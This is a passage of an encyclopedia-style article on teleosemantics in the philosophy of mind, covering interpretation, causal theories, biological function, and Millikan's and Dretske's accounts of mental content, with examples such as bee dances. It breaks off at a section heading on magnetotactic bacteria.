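# Teleosemantics: grounding what mental states represent and aim at in selection history

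## Content, interpretation and biological function before 1984

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind that use biological function to explain why a mental state is about one thing and not another. According to these theories, a brain state represents what it does because of the function that a history of selection or learning gave to it, or to the mechanisms that make and use it. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau each published a version in 1984, and Fred Dretske followed in 1986. These theories drew on two older debates, one about whether having a belief amounts to anything more than being interpretable as having it, and one about what biologists mean when they say that the heart is for pumping blood.

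The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates misrepresentation with a small mistake. Wind blows some crumpled paper down the street, and out of the corner of your eye you see it as a cat. A state we can call CAT has occurred in your brain. The paper is the state's target, the thing to which you applied it on this occasion. The state's content is *cat*. Content is what a mental state is about, and it determines when the state is true or accurate or, in the case of a desire, satisfied. Here the content does not match how things are, so the state misrepresents the paper.

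If you see a small, pale piece of paper moving close to the ground and take it for a cat, you have made a mistake. But you would have been right if your mental state CAT had meant *small pale thing moving close to the ground*. Something must therefore make the state mean *cat* instead, and a list of the neurons that fired does not obviously include it.

### Content as the best interpretation

One influential account of content from the 1970s starts from the interpreter. Donald Davidson, in essays from 1973 onwards, asked how someone could come to understand a foreign speaker without a dictionary or any knowledge of what the speaker believes. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker holds true, and in which circumstances. But what people say depends both on what they mean and on what they believe, so the interpreter cannot work out either one first. Davidson proposed a principle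 of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right about the surroundings and mostly consistent, and looks for the assignment of meanings and beliefs that best fits this assumption. On Davidson's view, a fully informed interpreter who worked in this way would learn all there is to know about what the speaker means and believes.

Daniel Dennett reached a related view by considering how we predict behaviour. You can predict a chess computer's next move from its physics or from its program, but it is usually much quicker to assume that the machine wants to win, knows the position and will play the best move it can find. Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance. Someone who adopts it treats a system as a rational agent, with the beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation, and predicts its behaviour on that basis. In "True Believers" (1981)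 he held that having beliefs and desires is just being a system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted this way across a wide range of cases.

The interpretation theory can account for false beliefs, such as mistaking a crumpled paper for a cat. If you stop, crouch and hold out a hand, the interpretation that makes sense of your behaviour is that you believed a cat was there and wanted to stroke it. The principle of charity requires most of your beliefs to be true, but it allows an occasional false one like this. The theory also respects how beliefs and desires work together, since believing that a cat is near leads to crouching only in someone who likes cats. It fits how people find out what others think, which is largely by watching and listening. The theory doesn't make content a matter of whim or require an onlooker. Dennett insisted that whether the intentional stance works on a given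 animal is an objective matter, and it would remain one even if nobody ever tried it.

Still, content on this view depends on what the best interpretation *would* be. If two assignments of belief and desire fit the behaviour equally well, there is no fact about which is correct. Davidson accepted this, and compared the assignments to Fahrenheit and Celsius readings of the same temperature. The view also seems to reverse the usual order of explanation. We ordinarily say that you crouched because you took the paper for a cat, and that the interpretation is correct because you already had that belief.

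Anyone who wants to keep the usual order has to find some fact about CAT, or about the creature that has it, that fixes the content regardless of whether anyone interprets the creature or which interpretation predicts best. They must also describe that fact without using words like "means" and "believes", or their explanation of content will be circular.

### Why causes alone leave no room for error

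Causation is the obvious candidate. Cats cause CATs, and they do so whether or not anyone is interpreting. The crude causal theory says just this: a state of type R represents Cs if and only if Cs cause Rs. (Few philosophers have held it in so bare a form, but its failure shaped nearly everything that came after.) Jerry Fodor set out the trouble in 1987, and it takes only a few steps:

1. By the theory, CAT represents whatever causes CATs.
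2. On the street, crumpled paper caused a CAT.
3. So crumpled paper is among the things that CAT represents.
4. So CAT was accurate when the paper set it off.

If a state represents whatever triggers it, then it can't misrepresent anything. When crumpled paper triggers CAT, the content of CAT becomes *cat or crumpled paper*, so applying it to the paper is no longer a mistake. The same is true of any other mistake, because each new trigger is added to the content. Fodor calls this the disjunction problem, after the "or".

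The problem also arises when no one makes an error. Suppose a friend's talk about his childhood dog reminds you of your childhood cat. You have made no mistake, since you are thinking of a cat and know that you are. Yet talk of a dog caused your CAT thought, so the theory gives CAT the content *cat or talk of dogs*. To show that the content is *cat*, the theory must exclude talk of dogs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, explaining how error is possible and how content gets fixed are therefore a single task.

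Identifying what CAT represents with its most frequent cause does not help much, since in a windy street with few cats, paper might set off CATs more often than cats do. A more promising repair restricts the theory to good conditions, so that CAT represents whatever causes it when things are going as they should. But this requires an account of good conditions. Defining them as the conditions in which only cats cause CATs assumes the content the theory was meant to explain. Defining them as the conditions in which the visual system is working properly leaves "properly" to be explained. Even Fodor, in the later theory of content he offered as a rival to teleosemantics, refers to an "intact" perceiver, which looks like the same notion.

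The causal theory lacks a standard that a state can fail to meet. Biology already appears to have such standards. For example, not pumping blood counts as a failure for a diseased heart but not for a stone.

### Wright and Cummins on hearts

With every beat, a heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. Carl Hempel argued in 1959 that the difference lies in what the organism needs, since circulation secures a condition for its proper working and heart sounds do not. He then had difficulty saying what such a statement explains. Artificial pumps can also circulate blood, so one cannot deduce that a vertebrate has a heart from the fact that it needs circulation.

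Larry Wright's article "Functions" (1973), which in the judgement of Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, decisively changed the direction of the debate, put the explanation of why the thing is there at the centre. In the wording of his 1976 book, the function of X is Z if and only if

- Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
- X is there because it does Z.

Pumping passes both tests, but thumping passes only the first, since hearts are not there because they thump. Wright wanted the formula to cover tools as well as organs, and to be usable by both creationist and Darwinian biologists, so he left open what sort of process the "because" refers to.

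That openness makes Wright's analysis too broad. A man gripping an electrified pole has current running through him because he is holding on, and he is still holding on because the current prevents him from letting go. This satisfies both clauses of the analysis, so it implies that his grip has the function of letting electricity through him. Wright later conceded the counterexample and added that the consequence must be a "virtue", which for natural selection means an adaptive one.

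Malfunction is the more serious problem for anyone who hopes to base a theory of error on functions. If a heart is so malformed that it never pumps, circulation is not a consequence of its being there. By the first clause, pumping is therefore not its function, and we can no longer say that the heart is failing at anything. We could read X as hearts in general instead of this particular organ, but we would then have to explain why the malformed heart belongs with the working ones. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, presses this question against every account that starts from what typical members of a category can do.

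Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, rejected the idea that functions explain why a thing is there. He allowed that "because it casts a shadow that tells the time" explains the presence of a sundial's pointer, because it gives someone's reason for putting it there. But if the "pointer" is a lump of stone that fell into place when an old building collapsed, the same answer explains nothing, even if villagers have told the time by it for centuries. Nobody put hearts in vertebrates, so for Cummins, explaining a heart's presence by what it does means citing something that played no causal part in its getting there.

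On his account, functions instead explain how a larger system does what it does. An item x has the function of φ-ing in a system s, relative to an analysis of some capacity of s, when x can φ in s and the analysis adequately explains the capacity partly by appeal to x's ability to φ. An assembly line can produce a car because each station can do its own simpler task, and the task cited in this explanation is the station's function. The heart "functions as a pump" relative to an analysis of how the body transports food, oxygen and waste. "The heart functions as a noise-maker" sounds wrong because hardly anyone has a use for an analysis in which the noise matters.

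Much of physiology proceeds in this way, and defenders of selection-based accounts do not deny it. But two features of Cummins's account make it a poor base for a theory of content. First, a function is relative to the capacity that someone has set out to explain. Cummins considered an analysis of the "circulatory noise" of mammals in which the heart's function is to produce the throb. He set it aside as too simple to be interesting, but admitted that this is a matter of degree. Second, the account assigns functions to things that are not *for* anything. Millikan's example is clouds, which have the function of making rain in an analysis of how soil stays moist. If CAT drew its content from functions of this sort, the content would shift with the explainer's project, much as it does on the interpretive view.

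The second feature, a consequence that Cummins himself states, is that whatever has the function of pumping in a system must be able to pump there. A heart that cannot pump therefore lacks that function, so its not pumping is not a malfunction. Some philosophers accept this and say that biology can do without malfunction, or that abnormal functioning is just statistically unusual functioning. The statistical reply has trouble with ordinary cases such as mating displays, which are for attracting mates even though most may well attract none.

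### Selection for a property

The account that most teleosemanticists came to rely on keeps Wright's idea that functions explain why things exist, and identifies selection as the process responsible. Garson, a philosopher of biology, illustrates this with biologists' claim that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. Cummins was right that the effect of one zebra's stripes cannot explain why that zebra has them. But the effect of earlier zebras' stripes can help explain why zebras have stripes today, because those stripes deterred flies and their owners therefore left more offspring, which inherited the stripes.

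This gives the etiological function of an item ("etiological" meaning to do with causal history): the effect for which selection favoured past items of the type, and which explains why such items exist now. Neander (1991) defended the idea as an account of what biologists themselves mean by function. Her definition, which Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, quotes in full, contains two conditions. The function of an item X in an organism O is to do whatever items of X's type did that

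- contributed to the inclusive fitness of O's ancestors (roughly, their success in passing on their genes, counting the copies carried by relatives), and
- caused natural selection to favour the genotype that X expresses.

Neander's own term is "proper function", which Millikan uses for a wider notion.

Go back to the heart that never pumped. Nothing in the definition asks what this heart does or can do. It asks what ancestral hearts did, and they pumped, and their pumping is why the genes for building hearts spread. The malformed heart descends from them, so pumping is its function and it is malfunctioning. (By the same reasoning, an exact duplicate of a heart that came together by accident would have no function at all, a result that Millikan accepts.)

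An effect must meet both conditions to count as a function, as the segregation distorter gene in fruit flies illustrates. In males with one copy, the gene disables sperm that carry the rival version, and so ends up in 95 to 99 per cent of the working sperm. This effect explains why the gene persists, but biologists do not call it the gene's function. It is not a function on Neander's definition either, because it contributed nothing to the fitness of the flies' ancestors.

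Critics have asked whether the definition is circular, because it refers to "items of X's type". If being a heart already means having the function of pumping, the definition uses function to define function. Neander and Alexander Rosenberg replied in 2012 that one can identify the type by descent, tracing the lineage that leads to the item and dividing it wherever selection for the effect in question starts or stops. These divisions also account for organs that have changed their use. A penguin's flippers descend from forelimbs that selection once favoured for flight, but that selection ended long ago, so a penguin that cannot fly has nothing wrong with it.

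All of this depends on the idea of an effect *for which* selection favoured something, which Elliott Sober clarified in 1984 by distinguishing selection *for* a property from selection *of* it. Polar bears with warm coats left more offspring than bears with thinner ones. The warm coats were also the heavy ones, so bears with warm coats and bears with heavy coats had the same average reproductive success. But warmth helped the bears to live and weight did not, so there was selection *for* warm coats and only selection *of* heavy ones. Selection for a property, in Sober's words, means that having it "causes success in survival and reproduction". Likewise, the heart was selected for pumping blood, not for the thumping sound that accompanies it.

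Applying the distinction requires knowing which property was causally responsible. Buller argues that this takes a Cummins-style analysis of how the trait contributed to survival or reproduction, and that the two accounts are therefore less opposed than their defenders suppose. He seems right, but conceding this does little to weaken the etiological account, because the capacity being analysed is now fitness, which selection itself singles out, rather than whatever interests an investigator.

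Millikan argues that we can't replace history with a creature's present dispositions under normal conditions, because nobody can say what normal conditions are without going back to history. A mouse is disposed to run from cats, but not under water or without oxygen. If normal conditions are the average conditions for mice, then throwing every mouse but one into outer space would change what is normal for the one left behind. If they are the best possible conditions for mice, they include a world without cats. The conditions that matter are those in which running from cats actually helped earlier mice to survive.

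### What sort of norm a function is

Philosophers often call functions normative, in a sense that is easily misunderstood. A function is a norm in that it sets a standard by which an item can be defective. Millikan contrasts "defective" with "borderline". A monograph may be a borderline case of a book without being a defective one. The standard is a fact about what selection favoured items of this type for doing in the past, and it does not imply that anyone ought to do anything. The hooks on a tapeworm's head have the function of gripping the gut wall, so a hook that cannot grip is defective, even though no one has any reason to wish it better.

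Most proponents of teleosemantics say the same of content. Your CAT was wrong about the paper in the same way that the hook is defective, because it fell short of a standard set by history. Whether you ought to have looked more carefully is a separate question. The theory is therefore consistent with Hume's warning against deriving an "ought" from an "is", since it doesn't try to derive an "ought". But someone who thinks that meaning carries real obligations, so that having the concept *cat* already puts you under a duty to apply it only to cats, will find that the theory leaves those obligations out.

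In 1957 Roderick Chisholm stressed that a physical relation needs both of its terms to exist, whereas people can hope to meet unicorns. Functions also resemble mental states in this respect, because a thing can have a function even if what it is for never exists or happens. A mating display that attracts no mate is still for attracting mates, just as a false belief is still about something. In *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, Godfrey-Smith (1998) says that the advantage of these theories over other naturalistic ones is how they handle error, and that their most disputed consequence is that a creature's history affects what it is thinking now.

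Teleosemanticists make two claims about this kind of content that are easy to confuse. They claim that it has original intentionality, which means that no other state or being that was already about something conferred its aboutness, and that it is independent of interpretation. A fuel gauge has only the second property. Its needle is about the level in the tank only because engineers intended it to be, so its aboutness is derived. Yet given those intentions, a needle stuck at "full" over an empty tank is wrong even when nobody is there to read it, and would still be wrong if some other reading of the needle predicted the car's behaviour better. The reverse is arguably true of Davidson's speaker, whose beliefs do not get their aboutness from anyone else's, but who still believes whatever the best interpretation would say they believe.

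Natural selection seems able to supply functions that depend on neither an earlier mind nor an interpreter. It has no thoughts or plans, and talk of what "Mother Nature" intended is a figure of speech. Taken literally, such talk would make the content of our thoughts as derived as the needle's. Whether ancestral hearts spread because they pumped also doesn't depend on who is describing them, although Dennett later argued that functions are themselves a product of interpretation. But a heart has a function and represents nothing, so to give CAT a content, a theory must still say which functions make a state a representation, and how a function could single out cats.

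## Millikan's account from 1984, in which the user of a representation fixes its content

Millikan's answer to both questions starts from the system that uses a representation. She set it out in *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and gave a shorter version in the article "Biosemantics" (1989). On her account, a representation stands between two systems that evolved to work together, a producer that makes it and a consumer that uses it to get something done. For example, when a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers hear the splash and dive. The beaver that slaps is the producer of the splash, and the beavers that dive are its consumers.

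The consumer fixes the content. To find out what a representation is about, you follow three steps:

1. Identify the consumer, the system whose activity the representation guides.
2. Find out what earlier systems of that type did that kept such systems in existence.
3. Take the occasions on which they managed this with the help of the representation, and ask what the representation had to correspond to for them to succeed.

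A representation's content is whatever it had to correspond to for its user's response to succeed. Past beavers that dived at the sound of a splash benefited only when a predator was nearby; otherwise they lost feeding time. The habit persisted because of the times when the splash coincided with danger, so the content of the splash is roughly *danger here, now*.

Millikan calls danger a Normal condition for the beavers' response. A Normal condition is one we must cite to explain how an item's ancestors performed their function. She capitalizes the word to show that it does not refer to what usually happens.

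But danger is only one of the Normal conditions. A beaver cannot dive to safety without oxygen in its blood, so why isn't the splash about oxygen too? Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013) explain Millikan's answer in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume of essays on her work. The time and place of a splash vary with the time and place of danger, but not with anything to do with oxygen. A representation needs what Millikan calls a mapping rule, which pairs each possible sign with a possible state of the world, so that a change in the sign goes with a change in what it represents. A sign's content is the Normal condition that figures in the rule. Honeybees have a richer rule than beavers, whose very simple one pairs a splash at a certain time and place with danger at that time and place.

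### The honeybee's dance

A forager that has found a good patch of flowers goes back to the dark hive and dances on the vertical surface of the comb. She runs forward in a straight line, waggling her body, then circles back and does it again. Karl von Frisch, an Austrian zoologist, worked out the code in the 1940s. The angle between the run and straight up matches the angle between the flowers and the sun, as seen from the hive. The longer the waggling run lasts, the further away the flowers are. A common rule of thumb is one kilometre for each second, though the rate differs between kinds of honeybee and with the landscape. With angles measured clockwise, the mapping rule is:

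- compass bearing of the nectar = compass bearing of the sun + angle of the run from vertical
- distance to the nectar ≈ 1 km × duration of the run in seconds

Suppose the sun is due south, at a bearing of 180 degrees. The rule then gives these pairings:

| Angle of the run | Duration | Where the nectar has to be |
|---|---|---|
| Straight up | 1 second | 1 km away, due south (180°) |
| 40° to the right of vertical | 1 second | 1 km away, to the south-west (220°) |
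| 40° to the right of vertical | 2 seconds | 2 km away, to the south-west (220°) |
| Straight down | half a second | 500 m away, due north (0°) |

If the bee's waggle run points ten degrees further to the right, the corresponding place is ten degrees further around the hive. If the run lasts twice as long, the place is twice as far away. The rule also depends on the sun's position, so the same dance corresponds to a different place by late afternoon.

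The three steps give each dance its content. The consumers are the mechanisms in the follower bees that turn the dance's pattern into a direction and length of flight. These mechanisms exist today because earlier ones got bees to nectar. The earlier ones could do this in the way that explains their survival only when there was nectar at the place the rule pairs with the dance. The dance in the third row therefore represents nectar two kilometres away on a bearing of 220 degrees.

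If the followers fly there and reach a meadow that a farmer mowed an hour ago, they find no nectar. The dance was false, even though real nectar caused it and the dancer did nothing wrong. If the nectar is still there, but an injury to the dancer's sense of gravity makes her run at 60 degrees instead of 40, her dance represents nectar at a bearing of 240 degrees and is false if there is none there. This is because, on Millikan's theory, the dance's content depends on where the followers' mechanisms have to find nectar when they use the dance in the way that explains their survival. If content came from causes, the dance would represent the flowers she actually visited.

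An injured bee's dance might also happen to correspond to a patch of flowers that she has never visited. The dance would then be true, and the bees that followed it would feed as well as they would after any other true dance. Ryder and colleagues report that Millikan makes the same point about people. If someone concludes from bad evidence that a friend is in the next room and happens to be right, the belief will serve as well as one based on good evidence. Millikan infers that selection favours producers for making true representations, however they do it. Neander disagrees about the senses. She holds that a sensory system has the function of responding to certain things, and so of producing states that carry information about them.

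In *Millikan's Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency*, Jacob reports another of Millikan's arguments against giving signs the function of carrying information. A thing's etiological function is one of its effects. Whether a sign carries information depends on how it was caused, and how a thing was caused cannot be one of its effects. This seems right about the sign, but it doesn't settle the matter for the mechanism that makes the sign, since producing a certain state in response to a certain stimulus is something a mechanism does.

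There are endless other ways to pair dances with places, such as measuring the angle from north instead of from the sun. Millikan prefers von Frisch's rule because the dance has to conform to it for the followers' mechanisms to get bees to nectar in the way they did in the past. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, objects that a one-to-one correspondence is too undemanding to explain what she uses it to explain. Any collection of dances corresponds one-to-one to any equally large collection of places under some pairing. The way the bees' own machinery turns angles and durations into flights singles out a particular pairing. Shea means this as a friendly amendment, and it leaves the contents of the dances unchanged.

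Millikan holds that a representation's content does not depend on an outside observer. Bees were following dances to nectar long before von Frisch decoded them, and on her account those dances already had contents and were true or false.

### Why a signal can be false most of the time

Beavers are easily alarmed, and many of their splashes may be false. Suppose a beaver loses one unit of feeding when it dives needlessly, and a thousand units on average when it stays put with a wolf nearby. Selection then favours beavers that dive as long as more than one splash in a thousand coincides with danger, so it would still favour them if 99 per cent of splashes were false.

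The content of the splash remains *danger*, because the rare true splashes explain why beavers still respond to splashes. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, makes the same point about the eyeblink reflex, which may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. To spread, a type of item has to perform its function in some critical proportion of cases, which may be small and differs from one system to another. She points out that nobody could learn a language if too many of the sentences they heard in it were false.

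Millikan's theory handles frequent error better than the proposal that a state represents its most frequent cause. Even if crumpled paper sets off most of your CATs, they still represent cats, provided that cats explain the success of the systems that use them.

In *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, Withrington tests Millikan's theory using field studies of vervet monkeys, which provide real cases of error. Vervets have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When researchers played recordings of the calls, the monkeys ran into the trees at a leopard alarm, looked up and moved into cover at an eagle alarm, and looked down at a snake alarm. Young vervets give eagle alarms to many birds that are not raptors, and become more accurate as they grow up. Moving into cover helps against eagles, while running into the trees would make a monkey easier for an eagle to catch. So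 the theory seems to count a young monkey's alarm at a harmless bird as a mistake about eagles, as the researchers do.

### Descriptive, directive, and both at once

Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in 1957 that you can use a list of groceries in two ways. If the list doesn't match what is in your bag, the mistake is in what you bought when you are using it as a shopping list, but in the list when you are using it as an inventory. Millikan calls representations like the shopping list directive and those like the inventory descriptive.

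The proper function of a directive representation is to guide its consumers to bring about its satisfaction condition, the state of affairs that would fulfil it. Desires are directive representations. Most of them may go unsatisfied, and some, such as the desire to square the circle, can never be satisfied. They still have this function, because a thing can have a function that it rarely or never performs.

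A representation is descriptive because a certain condition has to hold for its consumers to succeed. Suppose you believe that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. The belief might help you stay dry, or work out whether Susan returned the umbrella she borrowed. For it to help with either task in the way such beliefs are supposed to, the umbrella has to be in the closet, so that is what the belief represents.

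Some representations are both descriptive and directive. Millikan calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A hen that finds food calls to her chicks, and they come and eat. The call's function is to bring the chicks to the food, so its directive content is roughly *come here and eat*. Coming to the hen gets them fed only if there is food where she is, so the call's descriptive content is *there is food here now*. The call leads straight to the action; the chicks presumably do not form a belief about the food, combine it with a desire to eat and draw a conclusion. The same goes for the beaver's splash and the bee's dance.

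Millikan argues that such signals are more primitive than pure descriptions or pure directives. Before an animal can act on either of those, it must combine a description with a goal, or a goal with facts about how to reach it, which requires at least a simple form of practical inference. She therefore expects beliefs and desires to have evolved later, out of states that both described and directed. Human intentions may still do both. An intention to go home on Friday directs what you do, and also describes the future so that you can make other plans around it.

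Bees may be less simple than this suggests. There is evidence that a dance leads the bee to mark the nectar's position on an internal map, and that she ignores a dance for a spot where she knows there is a large body of water. Millikan replies that the mark on the map is itself a pushmi-pullyu representation, as long as the bee uses it only to fly there. This condition matters because a bee that checks a dance against her memory of a lake seems to be doing something closer to inference than the chicks are.

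Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that the core claims of teleosemantics make the category too broad. If simple representations are pushmi-pullyu states, he says, then all representations must be, and the category loses one of its main motivations. The worry arises because a consumer always has an effect to bring about and a condition under which it succeeds, so any state that guides a consumer could apparently get directive content from the effect and descriptive content from the condition. One possible reply is that the umbrella belief serves a different goal each time you use it, so it does not direct you to bring about any particular outcome.

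Ward (2026) sets a stricter test, on which a directive state must make a specific contribution to reaching an outcome under varying conditions, and must be separable from any particular behaviour. The hen's call seems to have only one response attached to it, so it might have no directive content by this test. Its descriptive content would be unaffected, since the test concerns only what a state directs.

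### Direct, derived and adapted functions

Bees perform dances that no bee has performed before, and people have thoughts that nobody has had before. A theory that relies on history needs to explain how something new can have a function. Millikan does this by giving her definition of a proper function two clauses. Roughly, an item A has F as a proper function if either

1. A is a copy of earlier items that did F, partly because of the features that A has copied from them, and A exists because they did F; or
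2. A is the product of a device that has F as a proper function, and that normally gets F done by making something like A.

Functions under the first clause are called direct, and those under the second are called derived. Millikan says the definition covers learned behaviour, customs, words and tools as well as organs.

Millikan's standard example is the mechanism in a chameleon's skin that rearranges pigment until the animal matches its background. (Chameleons seem to change colour largely to signal to one another, but a flatfish matching the seabed would illustrate the point equally well.) The mechanism has a direct function because earlier mechanisms of the same kind hid their owners and were reproduced as a result. This function is relational, since the mechanism is supposed to make the skin match whatever the chameleon is sitting on rather than produce a particular colour.

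When a chameleon sits on grey bark with patches of yellow lichen, the mechanism has the *adapted* proper function of producing a grey and yellow pattern. An adapted function is what a relational function amounts to in particular circumstances. The pattern on the skin has its own derived function, which is to hide this chameleon from predators, even if no chameleon has ever had this pattern before. If the mechanism goes wrong and turns the skin bright red, the red skin still has the function of hiding the animal, although it can't perform it.

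Bee dances work the same way. Selection favoured the dance-making mechanism because it produced dances that stand in a certain relation to nectar. When a forager returns from flowers 1.7 kilometres away, 43 degrees clockwise from the sun, the mechanism has the adapted function of producing the matching dance. That dance then has the derived function of getting other bees to those flowers, even if no bee has danced it before.

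Millikan extends this to human thought, with examples such as the belief that persimmons cure mumps and the desire to climb Mount Everest backward. Presumably no ancestor benefited from either, but our ancestors did benefit from mechanisms that formed beliefs and desires to suit their circumstances, and from other mechanisms that used the results. Like a new pattern on the chameleon's skin, a new belief gets its function from the mechanisms that make and use it, together with the circumstances in which it arose.

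Learned concepts such as CAT fit the same pattern, even though there need not have been any selection for CAT in particular. On Millikan's view, there was selection for an ability to form new concepts of things one meets. When a child keeps meeting cats, that ability has the adapted function of producing a concept of cats, much as the chameleon's skin has the adapted function of matching the bark the animal is on. Her other mechanisms can then use the concept to guide what she chases, strokes or avoids.

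Producers and consumers may be hard to separate in a brain. Ryder and colleagues describe a challenge from Godfrey-Smith, who cites research suggesting that rats find their way with an internal map but have no separate part of the brain that reads it. Millikan accepts this, and replies that producer and consumer can share parts and operate at the same time. That seems fair, but it makes the first of her three steps, identifying the consumer, much harder for a thought than for a beaver's splash.

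A *derived function* is different from *derived intentionality*, which is the kind of intentionality a fuel gauge's needle has. The chameleon's pattern gets its function from a mechanism that need not be about anything. A thought can therefore have both a derived function and original intentionality, if the mechanisms that produce it did not get their functions from someone's thoughts.

### Contents that come out too specific

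The third step is to identify what had to be true for the consumer to succeed, which includes many conditions. Hall objected in 1990 that a frog gains nothing by eating an infected fly, or by snapping at a healthy one while a crow is waiting to eat the frog. The state that guides its tongue would then seem to represent *food that is not infected, with no crow standing by*, and so on without end. By the same reasoning, a bee's dance would represent nectar with no pesticide in it and no spider on the flower.

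Millikan has two ways of resisting this. One is to use only the least detailed explanation of past success. To explain in general how bees' ancestors got fed by following dances, we have to mention nectar in the right place, but we need to mention spiders only when we ask why some flights failed. The other is to require that what a sign represents varies with the sign, which is the requirement that removed oxygen from the content of the beaver's splash.

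Neander gave a case in which neither reply clearly works. A male hoverfly has a mechanism for detecting mates, which Millikan takes to represent female hoverflies. But mating did nothing to spread the mechanism when the female was infertile or a bird ate her before she could lay eggs. So the theory appears to imply that the content is *fertile female that nothing will eat soon*. Millikan replied in 2004 that the detector would have this content only if it were sensitive to recurring natural signs of fertility or of a long life, and that no such signs are available to it.

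Withrington answers that Millikan understands sensitivity as correlation, and that in his vervet example the leopard call does correlate with hungry leopards. Suppose that a leopard is nearby one per cent of the time, and that half the leopards are hungry. After a leopard call, the chance that a leopard is near rises to, say, 80 per cent. The chance that a *hungry* leopard is near then rises from 0.5 to 40 per cent, even though the caller can't tell a hungry leopard from a full one. Climbing a tree helped only when the leopard was hungry, so hunger seems to belong in the explanation of past success too. Requiring correlation excludes oxygen from the call's content, because oxygen is there with or without the call, but it doesn't exclude hunger.

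He adds a second condition, that what a signal represents must also be among the things that normally cause the sender to give it. The presence of a leopard causes a vervet to call, but the state of the leopard's stomach does not, so on his account the call is about leopards. This makes content depend partly on the producer, which Millikan rejected in "Biosemantics". The condition is still compatible with her point about accidental truth, because it concerns what normally causes calls of this type, and an individual call can still be true by luck.

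Withrington judges theories of content by whether they match the contents that researchers on animal behaviour ascribe. He cites a call that common marmosets give when they see insects but not when they see fruit. Other marmosets respond by searching for insects, and the researchers who studied the call describe it as signalling insect food. On Millikan's theory it should arguably represent protein, since protein is what makes insects worth a special call. The mismatch is real, but it may not be decisive, even for someone who rejects the remedy. A zoologist who writes "insect food" has usually been trying to establish whether the call is about insects or fruit, not whether it is about insects or protein. The hungry leopard example is more troublesome, because nobody seems to have any use for saying that the call in that case is about the leopard's appetite.

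### Quarks and tomorrow

Food and predators mattered to our ancestors for as long as they had brains. But people also think about quarks, which physicists first proposed in 1964, and about tomorrow, which hasn't happened yet. It is hard to see how selection could have favoured anyone for representing quarks, or how tomorrow could have helped cause a thought about it.

Beliefs about the future are the easier case for Millikan, because her theory doesn't require a thing to cause the representations of it. Dark clouds in the west may lead you to believe that it will rain tomorrow. The weather system they belong to will also bring the rain, so the belief and the rain have a common cause. If the belief leads you to bring in the hay tonight, that will have been necessary only if it rains, so the belief is about the rain. Millikan cites beliefs about the future as ordinary examples of signs that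 share a cause with what they represent. Withrington's extra condition would prevent the belief from being about the rain, since tomorrow's rain isn't among the causes of today's belief. He proposes the condition for animal signals and simple perception, where the problem doesn't arise in the same form, but his remedy for over-specific contents can't be applied unchanged to human thought.

In the case of quarks, Millikan can appeal both to the evolved ability to form concepts and to the history of the word. Concepts formed with this ability can have adapted functions that no one's ancestors needed. Millikan holds that speakers keep reproducing a word because it often enough affects hearers in the way the speakers want, and that hearers keep responding to it in the standard way because they benefit often enough. "Quark" has gone through this kind of process since 1964. When physicists succeed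 in using the word to pass on results and plan experiments, they do so partly because quarks exist and behave as the physicists say.

The rule is hard to state. We can describe the job of the chameleon's mechanism without mentioning content, since it has to make the skin match the surface underneath. But if we say the concept-forming mechanism's job is to produce concepts that correspond to real things, we still have to explain what it is for a concept to correspond to one thing rather than another. In the 1984 book, Millikan suggested that such a mechanism could test concepts by whether judgements reached in different ways agree. If looking, touching and asking other people keep giving the same answer about whether something is a cat, then CAT is probably tracking something real. Physicists have likewise found evidence of quarks in several kinds of experiment.

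Some teleosemanticists are less ambitious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "modest" theories, which use functions to explain directly only the content of simple representations and treat more complex concepts as built from those. BACHELOR, for example, might consist of MALE, ADULT and NOT MARRIED. A modest theory would then not need a selection history for QUARK, but it would require people who think about quarks to have a description that picks them out, and most of us have none. Someone who knows only that quarks are tiny particles can still wonder whether they have mass, and that thought is about quarks, not electrons.

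Millikan's own approach avoids this problem, because a concept's history can determine what it is about even when the person who has it knows very little. But the agreement test shows only that a concept tracks *something*. Judgements would agree just as well if QUARK stood for some other property that always accompanies quarks, so the test alone cannot determine the concept's content.

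## Dretske's account from 1986 to 1995, in which learning gives internal states their jobs

Fred Dretske, an American philosopher, asked what a sign reliably indicates and how it could acquire the job of indicating it, whereas Millikan asks what has to be true for the sign's users to succeed. His *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) explained belief through reliable connections between events, without using biological function. He added functions to his account in the article "Misrepresentation" (1986), made learning their main source in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), and extended the account to perceptual experience in *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995).

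### A relation that cannot be false

Dretske's basic relation is indication. A state of type R indicates a condition of type C when, under certain background conditions that he calls channel conditions, the probability of C given R is one.

In Dretske's neighbourhood, the doorbell rings only when someone is at the door, so its ringing indicates a visitor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts his variation, in which people start making door buttons out of nuts and squirrels press them. From then on, a ringing doorbell doesn't indicate a visitor, even when there is one. So indication can be local and temporary. It need not rest on a law of nature, though it can't be a mere coincidence. Nor must what is indicated cause what indicates it, since the two may have a common cause.

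Indication cannot be false. If R indicates C, then whenever R occurs under the channel conditions, C holds. If a doorbell rings with nobody at the door, the ring doesn't indicate a visitor, so it can't indicate one falsely. Millikan (1991), in *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics*, points out that a theory of content has to distinguish representations that are not true from things that are not representations. Indication alone does not distinguish them.

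Dretske's remedy was to say that R *represents* C when R has the function of indicating C. Since things do not always perform their functions, R can then occur without C and be wrong. As Feser (2010) explains in a summary of the argument, we take even a faulty doorbell's ring to mean that someone has pressed the button, because the doorbell's function is to indicate that. But a doorbell gets its function from the people who install it, so its aboutness is derived. Dretske needed a case in which nobody had assigned the function.

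### Bacteria that steer by magnets

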